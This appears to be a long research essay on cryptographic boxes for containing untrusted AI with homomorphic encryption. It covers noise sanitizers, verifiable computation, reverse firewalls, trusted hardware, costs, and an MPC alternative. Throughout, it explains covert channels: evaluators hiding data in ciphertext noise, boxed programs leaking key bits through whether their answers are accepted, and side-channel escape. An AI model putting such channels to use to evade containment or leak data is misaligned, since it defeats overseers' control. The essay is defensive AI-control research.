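A dishonest evaluator can choose the flooding noise instead of drawing it at random. If this noise ranges from −2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, the old noise is below 2²⁰, and the evaluator uses only multiples of 2²¹, the key holder can separate the two and read about 80 bits from each ciphertext. An answer of 8,000 ciphertexts could then carry 80 kilobytes. The washing machine leaves less room for a message because its fresh noise is much smaller. With the FHEW estimates, its last round could carry about 8 bits per ciphertext, or 8 kilobytes in all. If the evaluator encrypts its message first and fills in the low digits of the noise at random, the noise looks properly drawn to anyone who doesn't have the key to that message.

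The evaluator of a boxed AI can't read the AI's memory, but it can still copy that memory into the noise. Suppose x is an encrypted bit of the memory. In the toy scheme, the evaluator can use programmable bootstrapping to produce a ciphertext with phase 4x instead of the usual 16x, then add it to an encrypted answer of 3. The resulting phase is 48 if x is 0 and 52 if x is 1, plus a little noise. Both decrypt to 3, so the recipient notices nothing, but the key holder can read x from the phase.

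An honest evaluator with a poor random number generator can cause similar trouble. If the generator starts from a 32-bit seed, it has only about four billion possible outputs. The key holder can try every seed, subtract the flooding noise each would have produced, and see which one leaves plausibly small noise.

### Who should run the sanitizer?

A cloud server or a client that sanitizes its replies would only hurt itself by cheating. The evaluator in a box has no such reason to sanitize honestly, so the builder needs another way to ensure it.

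The simplest option is to sanitize on a separate machine that the builder trusts. The machine needs only the public keys and the final ciphertexts, so it can't decrypt anything. If it starts with a bootstrapping, as the washing machine does, it also removes whatever a dishonest evaluator has hidden in the noise, because the guarantee holds for any two ciphertexts of the same message. Flooding is less suitable because it assumes a bound on the old noise, which a dishonest evaluator can exceed.

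Alternatively, the evaluator can keep running the sanitizer but share control of the random numbers.

1. The evaluator picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it, a kind of sealed envelope that hides the number but prevents the evaluator from changing it later.
2. Another party then announces a random number of its own.
3. The evaluator adds the two, modulo the size of the range, and uses the sum.

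The evaluator can't steer the sum if the other party is honest, and the key holder can't calculate it because the evaluator's number stays hidden. But the evaluator must also prove that it used this sum without revealing its number, and proving this for an entire bootstrapping would take a lot of computation. The evaluator must also be kept from restarting the procedure freely, because with ten restarts it could choose among eleven sums and send up to 3.5 bits.

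A reverse firewall is a machine on the outgoing line that re-randomizes every message without access to any secrets. A sanitizer suits this role because it works on any ciphertext and preserves the message. The evaluator sanitizes each ciphertext first, and the firewall sanitizes it again. If the evaluator cheats, an honest firewall removes what was hidden in the noise. A cheating firewall receives only ciphertexts that an honest evaluator has already sanitized, so it has no information about the AI's history to add. The arrangement fails only if both are dishonest, or if the evaluator can pass the firewall extra information by another route.

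This seems the best choice for a box, since it doesn't depend on any single machine and needs no new proofs. It requires a second round of sanitization, which for 8,000 ciphertexts takes about three more hours on one processor thread with Kluczniak's method. But a firewall cleans only the noise. If a dishonest evaluator replaces the AI's answer with the entries of the secret key, the firewall will preserve them, so the key holder also needs evidence that the answer came from the right computation.

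## Can the evaluator prove that it ran the right computation?

Encryption alone gives the key holder no evidence of what the evaluator did. In Christiano's box, a dishonest evaluator could multiply the AI's answer by a freshly encrypted 1 instead of the real check bit. The result would be a valid ciphertext of the answer, even if the check had rejected it.

In verifiable FHE, as Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, define it, the evaluator returns a tag with the ciphertext, and the key holder checks the tag before accepting the answer. There are two main requirements:

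- Completeness: the key holder accepts every honest result.
- Soundness: no attacker with realistic computing power can get the key holder to accept a ciphertext that decrypts to anything other than f(x), except with negligible probability.

This kind of soundness concerns only the message. An evaluator that runs the program and the check but skips the sanitizer still returns the right message, so it breaks neither rule. A box therefore needs evidence about the ciphertext itself.

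### Short proofs

The most general method is a succinct proof, which takes far less time to check than the computation took to run. Such proofs rely on the fact that two different polynomials agree at very few points.

Take the earlier ring product with N = 2, in which (1 + 2X)(3 + X) became 1 + 7X. The evaluator claims this result and adds that it removed 2·(X² + 1) along the way. The claim is then

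(1 + 2X)(3 + X) = (1 + 7X) + 2(X² + 1).

The verifier picks a random number modulo 101, say 5, and substitutes it for X. The left side is 11·8 = 88 and the right side is 36 + 52 = 88. If the evaluator had claimed 1 + 8X, the right side would have been 93. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two points, so a false claim passes the check with probability at most 2/101. For a ring of degree 8,192 and a 254-bit prime, this bound is about 2⁻²⁴⁰.

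The evaluator must commit to its claim before it learns the random point. It can do this without exchanging messages by computing the point as a hash of the claim. A SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument) combines a huge number of such checks into one short proof. A SNARK also shows that the evaluator knows the intermediate values.

These proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions. Some also need a setup phase that involves a secret. Anyone who kept this secret could forge proofs, so the evaluator must not run the setup alone. A perfect proof shows only that the evaluator followed the agreed circuit. If the check in that circuit has a bug, the proof will still be valid.

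### Why lattice operations are costly to prove

Most proof systems work with whole numbers modulo one large prime, typically of 254 bits. A ring ciphertext consists of thousands of coefficients modulo a different, smaller number, and the evaluator has to prove each reduction to that modulus. Viand and colleagues prove fewer reductions by reducing products only when they nearly fill the 254 bits. With a 60-bit modulus split into two 30-bit parts, this cuts the total work of the reductions by a factor of eight.

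Rounding is harder to prove, because additions and multiplications can't express it directly. In their slides for *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues treat it as a division with remainder. To prove that 7,342 divided by 1,000 rounds down to 7, the evaluator supplies the remainder 342. The verifier checks that 7·1,000 + 342 = 7,342 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 999. Without the range check, the evaluator could claim 6 with a remainder of 1,342.

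One way to prove that a number lies in a given range is to write it in binary and show that each digit b satisfies b·b = b, but a 60-bit number then requires 60 equations. Another way is to look the number up in a table of permitted values. Cascudo and colleagues estimate that such a table for whole ring elements would have about 2^(300 × 32,768) entries, so they have to break the elements into smaller pieces.

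Viand and colleagues timed a very small computation, x·v + w followed by flooding, where x is the client's encrypted input and v and w are the server's private numbers. The ring degree was 8,192 and the modulus had 137 bits. Without a proof, the computation took 0.011 seconds.

| Method | Setup | Evaluator's time | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | None | 3,957 s | 278 s |
| Aurora | None | 3,750 s | 79 s |
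| Groth16 | 479 s | 473 s | 0.002 s |
| Rinocchio | 47 s | 305 s | 0.15 s |
| Trusted hardware | None | 1.1 s | Not reported |

Groth16 made the evaluator about 43,000 times slower, although the key holder could check the result almost instantly. A large quantum computer could forge Groth16 proofs because they rely on elliptic curves. That risk is less worrying than a future attack on the encryption, since a forged proof is useful only if it is made before the key holder accepts the answer.

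### Proving a bootstrapping

Bootstrapping is usually the most resource-intensive operation to prove. Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* reports that a direct attempt to prove TFHE bootstrapping ran out of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes, even with toy parameters.

The team then used the structure of TFHE's bootstrapping, which is a loop of 600 to 700 similar steps. For each step, the evaluator produces one proof that it carried out the step correctly and that the previous step's proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole loop. This reduced memory use enough for an ordinary laptop. The team also changed the ciphertext modulus to the prime that the proof system, plonky2, uses.

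*Proving Correct Execution of TFHE's Bootstrapping using plonky2* (Tremblay Thibault, 2025) reports that proving one bootstrapping took just under 20 minutes on a large cloud machine. The proof is about 200 kilobytes and takes less than 10 milliseconds to check. At 20 minutes each, proving one bootstrapping for each bit of an 8,000-bit answer would take about 111 days on one machine. The evaluator could spread the work over many machines, but the AI's run itself would involve far more than these 8,000 bootstrappings.

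Newer results improve parts of this. Deo and Tremblay Thibault (2026), in *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding*, obtained smaller proofs with a lattice-based method, but proving and checking became much slower. For encrypted matrix multiplication, which needs no bootstrapping, the poster *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* reports proofs of 183 to 250 kilobytes. The evaluator needs about half a second to 100 seconds, depending on matrix size. For large enough matrices, the client spends less time than it would need to multiply the unencrypted matrices itself.

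General-purpose proof systems, which can prove that any ordinary program ran correctly, are also getting faster. Zama found two of them at least 100 times slower than its own method. But a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* reports that its Jolt system proves over 10 million processor steps per second on a MacBook, with roughly 10,000 times as much work as running them. An ordinary bootstrapping of 0.14 seconds takes around half a billion steps, so Jolt might need one to a few minutes to prove it. This estimate is rough because a processor can do several simple steps at once.

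A box might not need a proof of the AI's whole run. Suppose the task is to factor a large number, and the check multiplies the proposed factors and compares the product with that number. It doesn't matter how the evaluator found the factors, so it only needs to prove that it correctly performed the check, the multiplication by the check bit and the sanitization. If it presents entries of the secret key as the answer, the check rejects them.

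This shortcut still leaves the evaluator a small channel. It can compute on the encrypted key entries, so it could submit the right factors if a certain entry is 1 and nonsense if it is 0. Whether the key holder accepts the answer would then reveal one bit of the key. With k acceptable answers, the evaluator could send up to log₂(k + 1) bits per run, the same limit as for the boxed program.

### Evidence inside the plaintext

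The key holder can also put test values into the message itself. Suppose the evaluator should square 5 in an exact scheme with slots like those of CKKS. The key holder fills four of eight slots with 5 and the others with 1, 2, 4 and 7, in a secret order. An honest evaluator returns four copies of 25, along with 1, 4, 16 and 49. To pass off a wrong answer by changing slots, the evaluator must guess which four contain the 5, with a 1 in 70 chance of being right.

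This simple version doesn't stop an evaluator that changes the function instead. Under encryption, the evaluator can compute v² for every v except 5 and return 26 for 5. All four copies agree and all the tests pass, even though the evaluator never learned which slots were which. In a box, it could run an interpreter that skips the check only for programs longer than the test programs.

Stronger schemes of this kind have had other limits. Viand and colleagues note that in an early one, by Rosario Gennaro and Daniel Wichs, checking the result takes as much work as doing the computation. A faster one supports only circuits of limited depth. They credit Sylvain Chatel and colleagues with the first scheme to handle arbitrary circuits efficiently in modern homomorphic encryption.

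Another approach is to run the prover under encryption, producing a succinct proof about the unencrypted computation instead of proving all the ciphertext operations. For a circuit with about a million gates, the forum post *FHE and SNARK* cites 20 minutes for this approach and 29 hours for proofs over ciphertexts, though the two figures come from different papers. *HELIOPOLIS*, by Aranha, Costache and colleagues, also takes this approach. According to a comparison by Cascudo and colleagues, HELIOPOLIS's method handles bootstrapping efficiently, but it doesn't support CKKS or let anyone without the key check the result.

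Evidence inside the plaintext has two drawbacks for a box. The key holder has to decrypt the evidence before checking it, so a rejection can reveal something about the key. The evidence also concerns only messages, so it can't show that the evaluator sanitized the ciphertext.

### Running the computation more than once

Ordinary homomorphic evaluation is deterministic, so two honest machines that start from the same ciphertexts and evaluation key should return exactly the same result. In the earlier toy addition, both would return ((39, 31), 6), which decrypts to 1. If a third machine returns ((39, 31), 22), which decrypts to 2, the key holder can spot the difference without decrypting.

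Running the computation on several machines and comparing the results takes only a few times as much work as a single run, far less than a succinct proof. But if all the machines share a faulty program or a corrupt operator, they will return the same wrong result. Floating-point versions of TFHE may also give slightly different results on different processors, so integer arithmetic is safer.

Blockchains already use this method. Fhenix's *FHE-Rollups*, a company white paper, describes earlier systems in which every node repeats the encrypted computation and the nodes then agree on the result. Fhenix instead proposes an "optimistic" design, which accepts each result by default and relies on others to challenge wrong ones. A box could use such a design only if the key holder waited for the challenge period to end before releasing the answer, because an answer can't be withdrawn once the recipient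 has seen it.

Sanitization complicates the comparison because honest machines that draw their own random numbers return different ciphertexts. The machines could compare their results before sanitizing them. They could also share one secret random seed, but then a single dishonest machine could give the seed to the key holder, who could use it to undo the sanitization.

### Trusted hardware

Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't tamper with. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that a particular program produced a particular output. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) combines attestation with ordinary FHE. The chip runs the homomorphic computation and returns the ciphertext with an attestation, which the client checks before decrypting. If the attestation includes a hash of the interpreter, changing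 even one of the interpreter's instructions would change the hash.

In Viand and colleagues' test, running the computation inside the protected area was about 100 times slower than running it outside, compared with 43,000 times slower for Groth16. The AI's code and answer stay encrypted inside the chip, so an attacker who can only read the chip's memory doesn't learn them. But the attacker might learn the sanitizer's random numbers, and could forge attestations if they also found the chip's signing key in memory.

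Viand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that attestation had mostly resisted practical attacks. *Meeting in the Middle* (Magri, Marsh and Gebheim, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack that taps the connection between the processor and its memory. This kind of attack is a serious concern in a box, where the evaluator's operator has physical access to the machine. Trusted hardware seems more useful as a second layer of protection than as the only one.

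### What a proof adds to security

Walter's *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?* explains that a proof of correct evaluation does not show whether the input ciphertexts were honestly generated. A dishonest evaluator can apply the identity function to a malformed ciphertext and truthfully prove that it did so. Such a proof therefore does not guarantee that a scheme is IND-CCA1 secure, contrary to what Viand and colleagues thought.

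*Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (Manulis and Nguyen, 2024) closed this gap by tying every result to valid original ciphertexts. We saw in the previous section why a scheme with a public bootstrapping key can't be IND-CCA1 secure, but that argument holds only if decryption accepts the encrypted key entries. Their construction gives the first IND-CCA1 secure scheme based on bootstrapping.

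It also meets a stronger definition, which Manulis and Nguyen call security against verified chosen-ciphertext attack (vCCA). The attacker may keep requesting decryptions after receiving the target ciphertext. For each request, the referee extracts the function and the original ciphertexts from the proof, and refuses to decrypt if the answer would depend on which message the target contains. For example, if the target encrypts 0 or 1, the referee refuses to decrypt the target plus an encryption of 0, but agrees to decrypt the target times 0. Manulis and Nguyen prove that vCCA is the strongest known notion that an FHE scheme can achieve.

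Their construction first makes fresh ciphertexts hard to forge. In the secret-key version, the key holder does this by attaching a keyed checksum to each one. The evaluator then uses a SNARK to prove that it evaluated them correctly. Walter points out that the evaluator usually also has to prove that it checked the inputs, which adds overhead, and that most practical SNARKs lack a technical property the construction needs.

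He proposes a less demanding alternative for a client that encrypts all the inputs itself. The client records the ciphertexts it sent and the function it requested, and accepts a result only with a proof that the evaluator applied that function to those ciphertexts. Ordinary SNARGs are enough for this. The resulting notion, semi-active security, is stronger than funcCPA but weaker than vCCA, and it neither implies IND-CCA1 nor follows from it.

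This suits a box, whose builder encrypts the AI once and knows the interpreter in advance. But the builder can't combine it with the shortcut of proving only the check, because the AI's proposed answer isn't among the recorded ciphertexts. Walter also assumes that evaluation is deterministic, so the definition would need extending to cover a sanitizer.

### Proving the sanitizer without undoing it

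A proof that reveals too much could restore the traces that sanitization removes. Suppose a ciphertext has a noise of 6 and the evaluator adds a flooding noise of 731. The key holder sees only the total, 737. If the proof reveals the 731, the key holder can subtract it and recover the 6. If it reveals the ciphertext from before the flooding, the key holder can read the 6 directly.

The proof therefore has to be zero-knowledge. The evaluator publishes the sanitized ciphertext c′ and proves that there are a ciphertext c and random numbers r, both of which it keeps secret, such that

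- c is the result of running the interpreter and the check on the recorded inputs,
- r is the sum of the evaluator's committed number and the number the other party announced, and
- c′ is the result of sanitizing c with r.

If the proof left out the condition on r, the evaluator could choose the random numbers and hide data in them. Without the condition on c, the evaluator could sanitize an encryption of anything.

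Viand and colleagues build such a combination from a circuit-private FHE scheme and a zero-knowledge proof. They require that the ciphertext and the tag together reveal nothing about the server's inputs beyond the answer. Keeping the circuit secret too would require a universal circuit that takes the secret circuit as input, which they think takes too much computation in most cases. A box already runs a universal circuit, the public interpreter, so this requirement adds no computation there.

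A proof that is not zero-knowledge could leak a lot. The proof of one TFHE bootstrapping is 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 million bits, which is 200 times as long as the 8,000-bit answer. Making the proof zero-knowledge involves mixing in random blinding values, as *FHE and SNARK* explains. But the evaluator chooses these values too, so it could hide an encrypted message in them for the key holder.

A safer arrangement is to have a separate machine check the proof and forward only c′. This machine must check the proof without the secret key, which Cascudo and colleagues' method allows. The reverse firewall from the previous section could check the proof and then sanitize the ciphertext. The evaluator would then need to prove only the deterministic computation, and the proof wouldn't need to be zero-knowledge as long as the firewall kept both it and the unsanitized ciphertext from the key holder.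 Hiding the traces would depend on the firewall, but this seems the more practical choice for now, given how much computation it takes to prove a bootstrapping.

If the evaluator has to prove the sanitization, flooding may take less computation than the small-noise methods. Adding a number and proving its range is fairly simple, and the times in the table above include both steps. For Kluczniak's sanitizer, the evaluator would have to prove that it ran a whole bootstrapping correctly and that it drew millions of Gaussian digits correctly from r.

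### Proofs for approximate answers

CKKS makes verification harder because even an honest result differs slightly from f(x). A check on the plaintext must tolerate small errors, so a dishonest evaluator can hide data in the last digits, just as a boxed program can.

Proofs over the ciphertext operations avoid this problem because the exact rules of CKKS determine every digit of the output, including the noise. Cascudo and colleagues designed a version of CKKS that makes such proofs easier by keeping the same ring throughout the computation. At ring degree 16,384, a multiplication takes 8.5 milliseconds instead of 7.2. They call the result the first practical verifiable computation for CKKS, but their comparison does not show whether it can handle bootstrapping efficiently.

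A proof doesn't prevent Li and Micciancio's attack, so the key holder still has to add noise before releasing the answer. Walter's definition covers only exact schemes, and he leaves extending it to approximate ones for future work.

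## What do real systems do, and could an AI be run this way?

The main homomorphic encryption libraries don't sanitize ciphertexts by default. Some add noise, but mainly to protect the secret key when the key holder shares decrypted results. OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* and Zama's *Security and cryptography* describe the current protections in two of these libraries, OpenFHE and TFHE-rs. The table also includes details from OpenFHE's developers on its forum.

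| Library and use | Default | Stronger option |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFHE, CKKS with one key | Noise about as large as the noise already in the answer | Flooding, about 30 bits above the existing noise |
| OpenFHE, threshold BFV and BGV | Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2²⁰ | Flooding mode |
| OpenFHE, threshold CKKS | No ready-made flooding mode | Flooding that the developer sets up by hand |
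| TFHE-rs | Bootstrapping fails with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸ | Noise squashing, which makes room for flooding before threshold decryption |

OpenFHE's default noise for CKKS reduces precision by about half a bit. It protects the key for at least 128 shared decryptions of the same or related ciphertexts, and in practice for at least 10,000. Developers can raise the limit by increasing a setting, M, from its default of 1. The noise then protects the key for at least 128·(M + 1)/2 decryptions, but answers lose a further ½·(log₂(M + 1) − 1) bits of precision. Guaranteeing a million decryptions requires an M of about 15,600, which reduces precision by about another 6.5 bits.

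This is still not enough for provable IND-CPA-D security, which requires the flooding mode, in which the user runs the computation once to estimate the noise and again to get the answer. *Appropriate error parameters for the noise flooding* gives a rule of thumb that s bits of statistical security require about 10 + s/2 bits of noise, for one decryption and ring degree 2¹⁵. The 30 bits mentioned in *In CKKS, does OpenFHE always add the noise before decoding?* would therefore give about 40 bits of security. A version of the library with 128-bit numbers allows 64 bits of security over 1,024 decryptions, but takes about four times as long. The noise estimate also has to cover the worst case, as Guo, Nabokov and colleagues showed with the attacks described earlier.

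The default noise in threshold BFV and BGV is safe for only a few hundred decryptions, according to a reply in *Security Guarantees and Best Practices for FIXED_NOISE_MULTIPARTY vs. NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY*. Developers who expect more decryptions have to switch on the flooding mode. For threshold CKKS, *Support for NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY in threshold CKKS?* recommends using the single-key flooding procedure and multiplying the noise estimate by the number of parties.

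Zama's defaults used to allow a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, on the assumption that key holders never shared decrypted results. The limit is now 2⁻¹²⁸, which prevents attacks that exploit wrong decryptions but doesn't hide the computation from the key holder. The advice in nmain's forum thread against using plain TFHE for secret circuits therefore still applies. Customers can also try to reconstruct a secret model from its answers alone, a risk raised in another reply in the thread. The server can make this harder by limiting each customer's queries, which it can count because each customer supplies its own evaluation key.

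Noise squashing is also optional, and the sample code in Zama's documentation leaves out the flooding that should follow it. A developer who copied the example would get a ciphertext that is ready for flooding but not yet protected.

The Go library Lattigo and Microsoft's SEAL leave more of the protection to the application. Microsoft warns that most homomorphic schemes have weaker security guarantees than ordinary encryption, and tells developers to read separate security guidance before building a product with SEAL.

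Standards work has begun with threshold decryption. NIST, the US standards institute, has called for submissions on threshold cryptography, and Zama's *Threshold FHE* is one of them, though it is not a standard. It covers TFHE, BFV and BGV, and offers noise flooding and a method that splits the value into bits.

Some leaks are in the message rather than the noise. OpenFHE warns that its function for adding up slots can leave extra information in the slots that don't hold the answer. Suppose four slots contain 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we want the sum of the first two. The evaluator rotates the slots by one place and adds the result to the original, which gives 3, 5, 7 and 5. The first slot holds the answer, but the recipient also sees the three other sums. A sanitizer would preserve these sums because they are part of the message, but the evaluator can remove them by multiplying the slots by 1,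 0, 0 and 0.

### What encrypted AI costs

Microsoft expects computations that already need a great deal of computing power on unencrypted data to be infeasible on encrypted data. For machine learning, it recommends CKKS, which can process thousands of numbers at once.

TFHE handles numbers individually. In *Let's Talk How TFHE Became Practical*, Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues report that multiplying two encrypted integers, apparently of 64 bits, takes 363 milliseconds on a server with 184 processor cores. It takes between 33 and 122 milliseconds on the two accelerators they report, eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors and an AMD card. An ordinary processor multiplies two unencrypted integers in about a nanosecond, so TFHE is tens of millions of times slower even on the faster accelerator.

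CKKS comes much closer to the speed of unencrypted computation. Cascudo and colleagues timed one multiplication at 7.2 milliseconds. The ring has 8,192 slots, which are all multiplied at once, so each product takes about 0.9 microseconds, roughly 1,000 times as long as without encryption.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much computation a language model would take. A model with a billion parameters needs about a billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word).

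- With TFHE at 33 milliseconds per product, one token would take about a year if the machine did the multiplications one after another.
- With CKKS at 0.9 microseconds, it would take about 15 minutes.

At 15 minutes per token, an AI that needed 10,000 tokens to work out an answer would take more than three months. These figures are original estimates, not measurements. The TFHE figure is too high for a machine that works on many small integers in parallel. The CKKS figure leaves out the time for bootstrapping, moving numbers between slots, and every operation other than multiplication, though graphics processors could offset some of that time.

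A box is also harder to run than a commercial service. A company that offers private predictions usually knows its own model, so it can multiply the customer's encrypted data by unencrypted numbers. In a box, the model's parameters are the untrusted program, so they have to be encrypted too. The public interpreter can be simple, because it only carries out the network's fixed sequence of operations on those parameters.

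Neural networks also need functions that aren't sums or products, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *SoK* (Xue, Xin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether FHE can handle a mixture of both kinds of operation. An early version, *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), explains that the polynomials CKKS uses to approximate comparisons are never accurate close to zero. Looking up each value in a table during bootstrapping is more exact, but it takes about a minute for 9-bit inputs and ten minutes for 12-bit inputs.

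The study also tested an exact alternative based on BGV that switches between one encoding for arithmetic and another for comparisons. On one processor thread, it took 46.9 seconds to multiply 100 pairs of 16-bit numbers and compare the products with other encrypted numbers. This was about 14 times faster than TFHE, but still almost half a second per result.

### Why the fast scheme has the harder noise problem

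CKKS answers still contain noise that can expose the key, and the small-noise sanitizers for exact schemes don't apply directly.

A box could run the network in CKKS and convert only the final answer to TFHE, where the evaluator can sanitize it. The slow conversion would matter less because the answer is short. But the conversion has to round numbers that still contain noise, so a hostile program could again place values at a rounding boundary, where the noise determines the result. The sanitizer would preserve that result because it is part of the message.

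This could reveal information about the key to someone who has the ciphertexts. The evaluator could prevent it by flooding the CKKS value before the conversion, using a worst-case bound on the noise. The answer would then need enough spare precision that the added noise doesn't change most results.

### Is a cryptographic box worth building?

Christiano's best argument is that encryption deals with channels nobody has thought of. Isolating an ordinary computer means blocking its network connection, radio emissions, heat and anything else a very capable AI might use. If the computer runs only encrypted code, these signals reveal nothing useful about the AI to anyone without the key. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, he concludes that the output is then the main thing left to control, and that it can pass through a filter of any complexity. He also argued in the discussion that the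 system around the encryption, where most security failures occur, would be very simple.

In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), Terrisse puts the probability that a superintelligence could find a flaw in even a well-tested box at about 95 percent. He would rather nobody ran a superintelligence at all, but thinks a 5 percent chance of containing it is worth having if someone does. His example of such a flaw is the 131-B2, a wartime encryption machine that used a provably secure cipher but gave off radio signals that revealed the messages.

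The argument holds only if the box doesn't make people more willing to run a dangerous AI. If a developer would not have run the AI without the box, a box that fails 95 times out of 100 does far more harm than good. Terrisse recognizes this danger and says people should never regard such boxes as safe.

*FHE Can't Save Us* argues against boxes mainly on the grounds that they would run too slowly. At the overheads it cites, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, a computation that normally takes one minute would take between 17 hours and two years. It says specialized chips might eventually reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, but doubts that AI companies would accept even that. Some of its figures now look too pessimistic. It gives nine seconds for multiplying two 32-bit integers, about 25 times as long as Gardrat and colleagues report for a large server. Its formula for the amount of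 computation needed also grows exponentially with the depth of the circuit. This is wrong for schemes with bootstrapping, where the amount grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations.

The conclusion still seems right for the largest models. The essay also assumes that developers would encrypt the AI's training, which takes far more computation than producing a single answer. Encrypting only the finished model would take less computation, but the AI would then have run unencrypted throughout its training. Developers who think the AI could escape through the computer's heat or radiation have to worry about that happening during training too.

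The essay's other main objection is that a successful box would concentrate power. Whoever held the key and controlled the check would decide whether to release a superintelligence's work. Threshold decryption can spread that decision across several institutions or countries, but they would still have to agree on the check, and someone would have to choose who gets a share of the key.

Christiano later became sceptical. In a discussion about whether to fund research on homomorphic encryption for AI safety, he wrote that he didn't expect side-channel attacks by very sophisticated AIs to be an important part of the problem. He expected companies to deploy AI widely, or use it internally, in ways that could cause a lot of trouble well before a tightly boxed AI could transform the world. He thought even a tenfold overhead would be hard to accept, and preferred ordinary side-channel protection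 with far less overhead. Another participant suggested isolated test computers inside metal cages, with one-way data links and a full reset after every test.

A box is useful only if people are willing to run a powerful AI just for a few short, checkable answers. That might be enough for a single important mathematical problem, but not for an AI that writes software or runs errands for millions of people. This seems the strongest objection, because faster encryption would not remove the limitation.

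### A box without lattice noise

In July 2026, Terrisse's *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* proposed replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s. He had found a flaw in the quantum scheme that his earlier plan relied on. The new plan applies Shamir's secret sharing, which threshold schemes use for keys, to the AI's code and data. For every secret number, three computers each hold one point on a random line, and none of them can find the number alone, however much computing power it has.

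To add two secrets, each computer adds its own points. To multiply them, each computer multiplies its own points. The products lie on a parabola instead of a line, so the three computers exchange messages to get back to a random line. In Terrisse's demonstration, the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle run any program, took only about three times as long as it did without protection. But all three sets of points were on one computer, so this figure doesn't include network delays.

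Terrisse recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometre apart to prevent leaks between them. A signal takes 3.3 microseconds to travel that far, and each layer of multiplications normally needs at least one exchange. The delay would slow an ordinary program considerably, but it should matter less for a neural network, which does most of its multiplications in parallel in relatively few layers.

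The method has no lattice noise, so no information can leak through noise. The slope of the final line could still reveal something about how the computers reached the answer, but they can prevent this by adding a random line through the origin. Slopes can take any value, so adding a uniformly random one hides the original perfectly. Ciphertext noise is harder to hide because it has to stay small enough for decryption to work.

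In exchange, the builder has to trust the operators of the three computers not to collude. Any two of them can combine their points and read the AI's code and memory, and the simple version also assumes that all three follow the protocol. For a builder who can find three independent operators, this looks more practical than FHE, though Terrisse hasn't tested it on anything close to a large AI.

### Where the noise channel ranks

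For a box that does use FHE, the noise is one of the smaller problems. Only someone with access to the key can read the noise, and that person may be able to decrypt the AI's whole memory anyway. Sanitizing 8,000 output ciphertexts takes a few hours on one processor thread, compared with months for the encrypted reasoning in the estimate above. The answer itself can carry thousands of bits, which no sanitizer can remove. A dishonest evaluator can do even more damage, and proving that it ran the right computation takes far more work than sanitizing the result.

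The ranking changes if the builder uses CKKS for speed and releases its answers without adding enough noise. The noise already in those answers could then expose the secret key, which would decrypt everything in the box.
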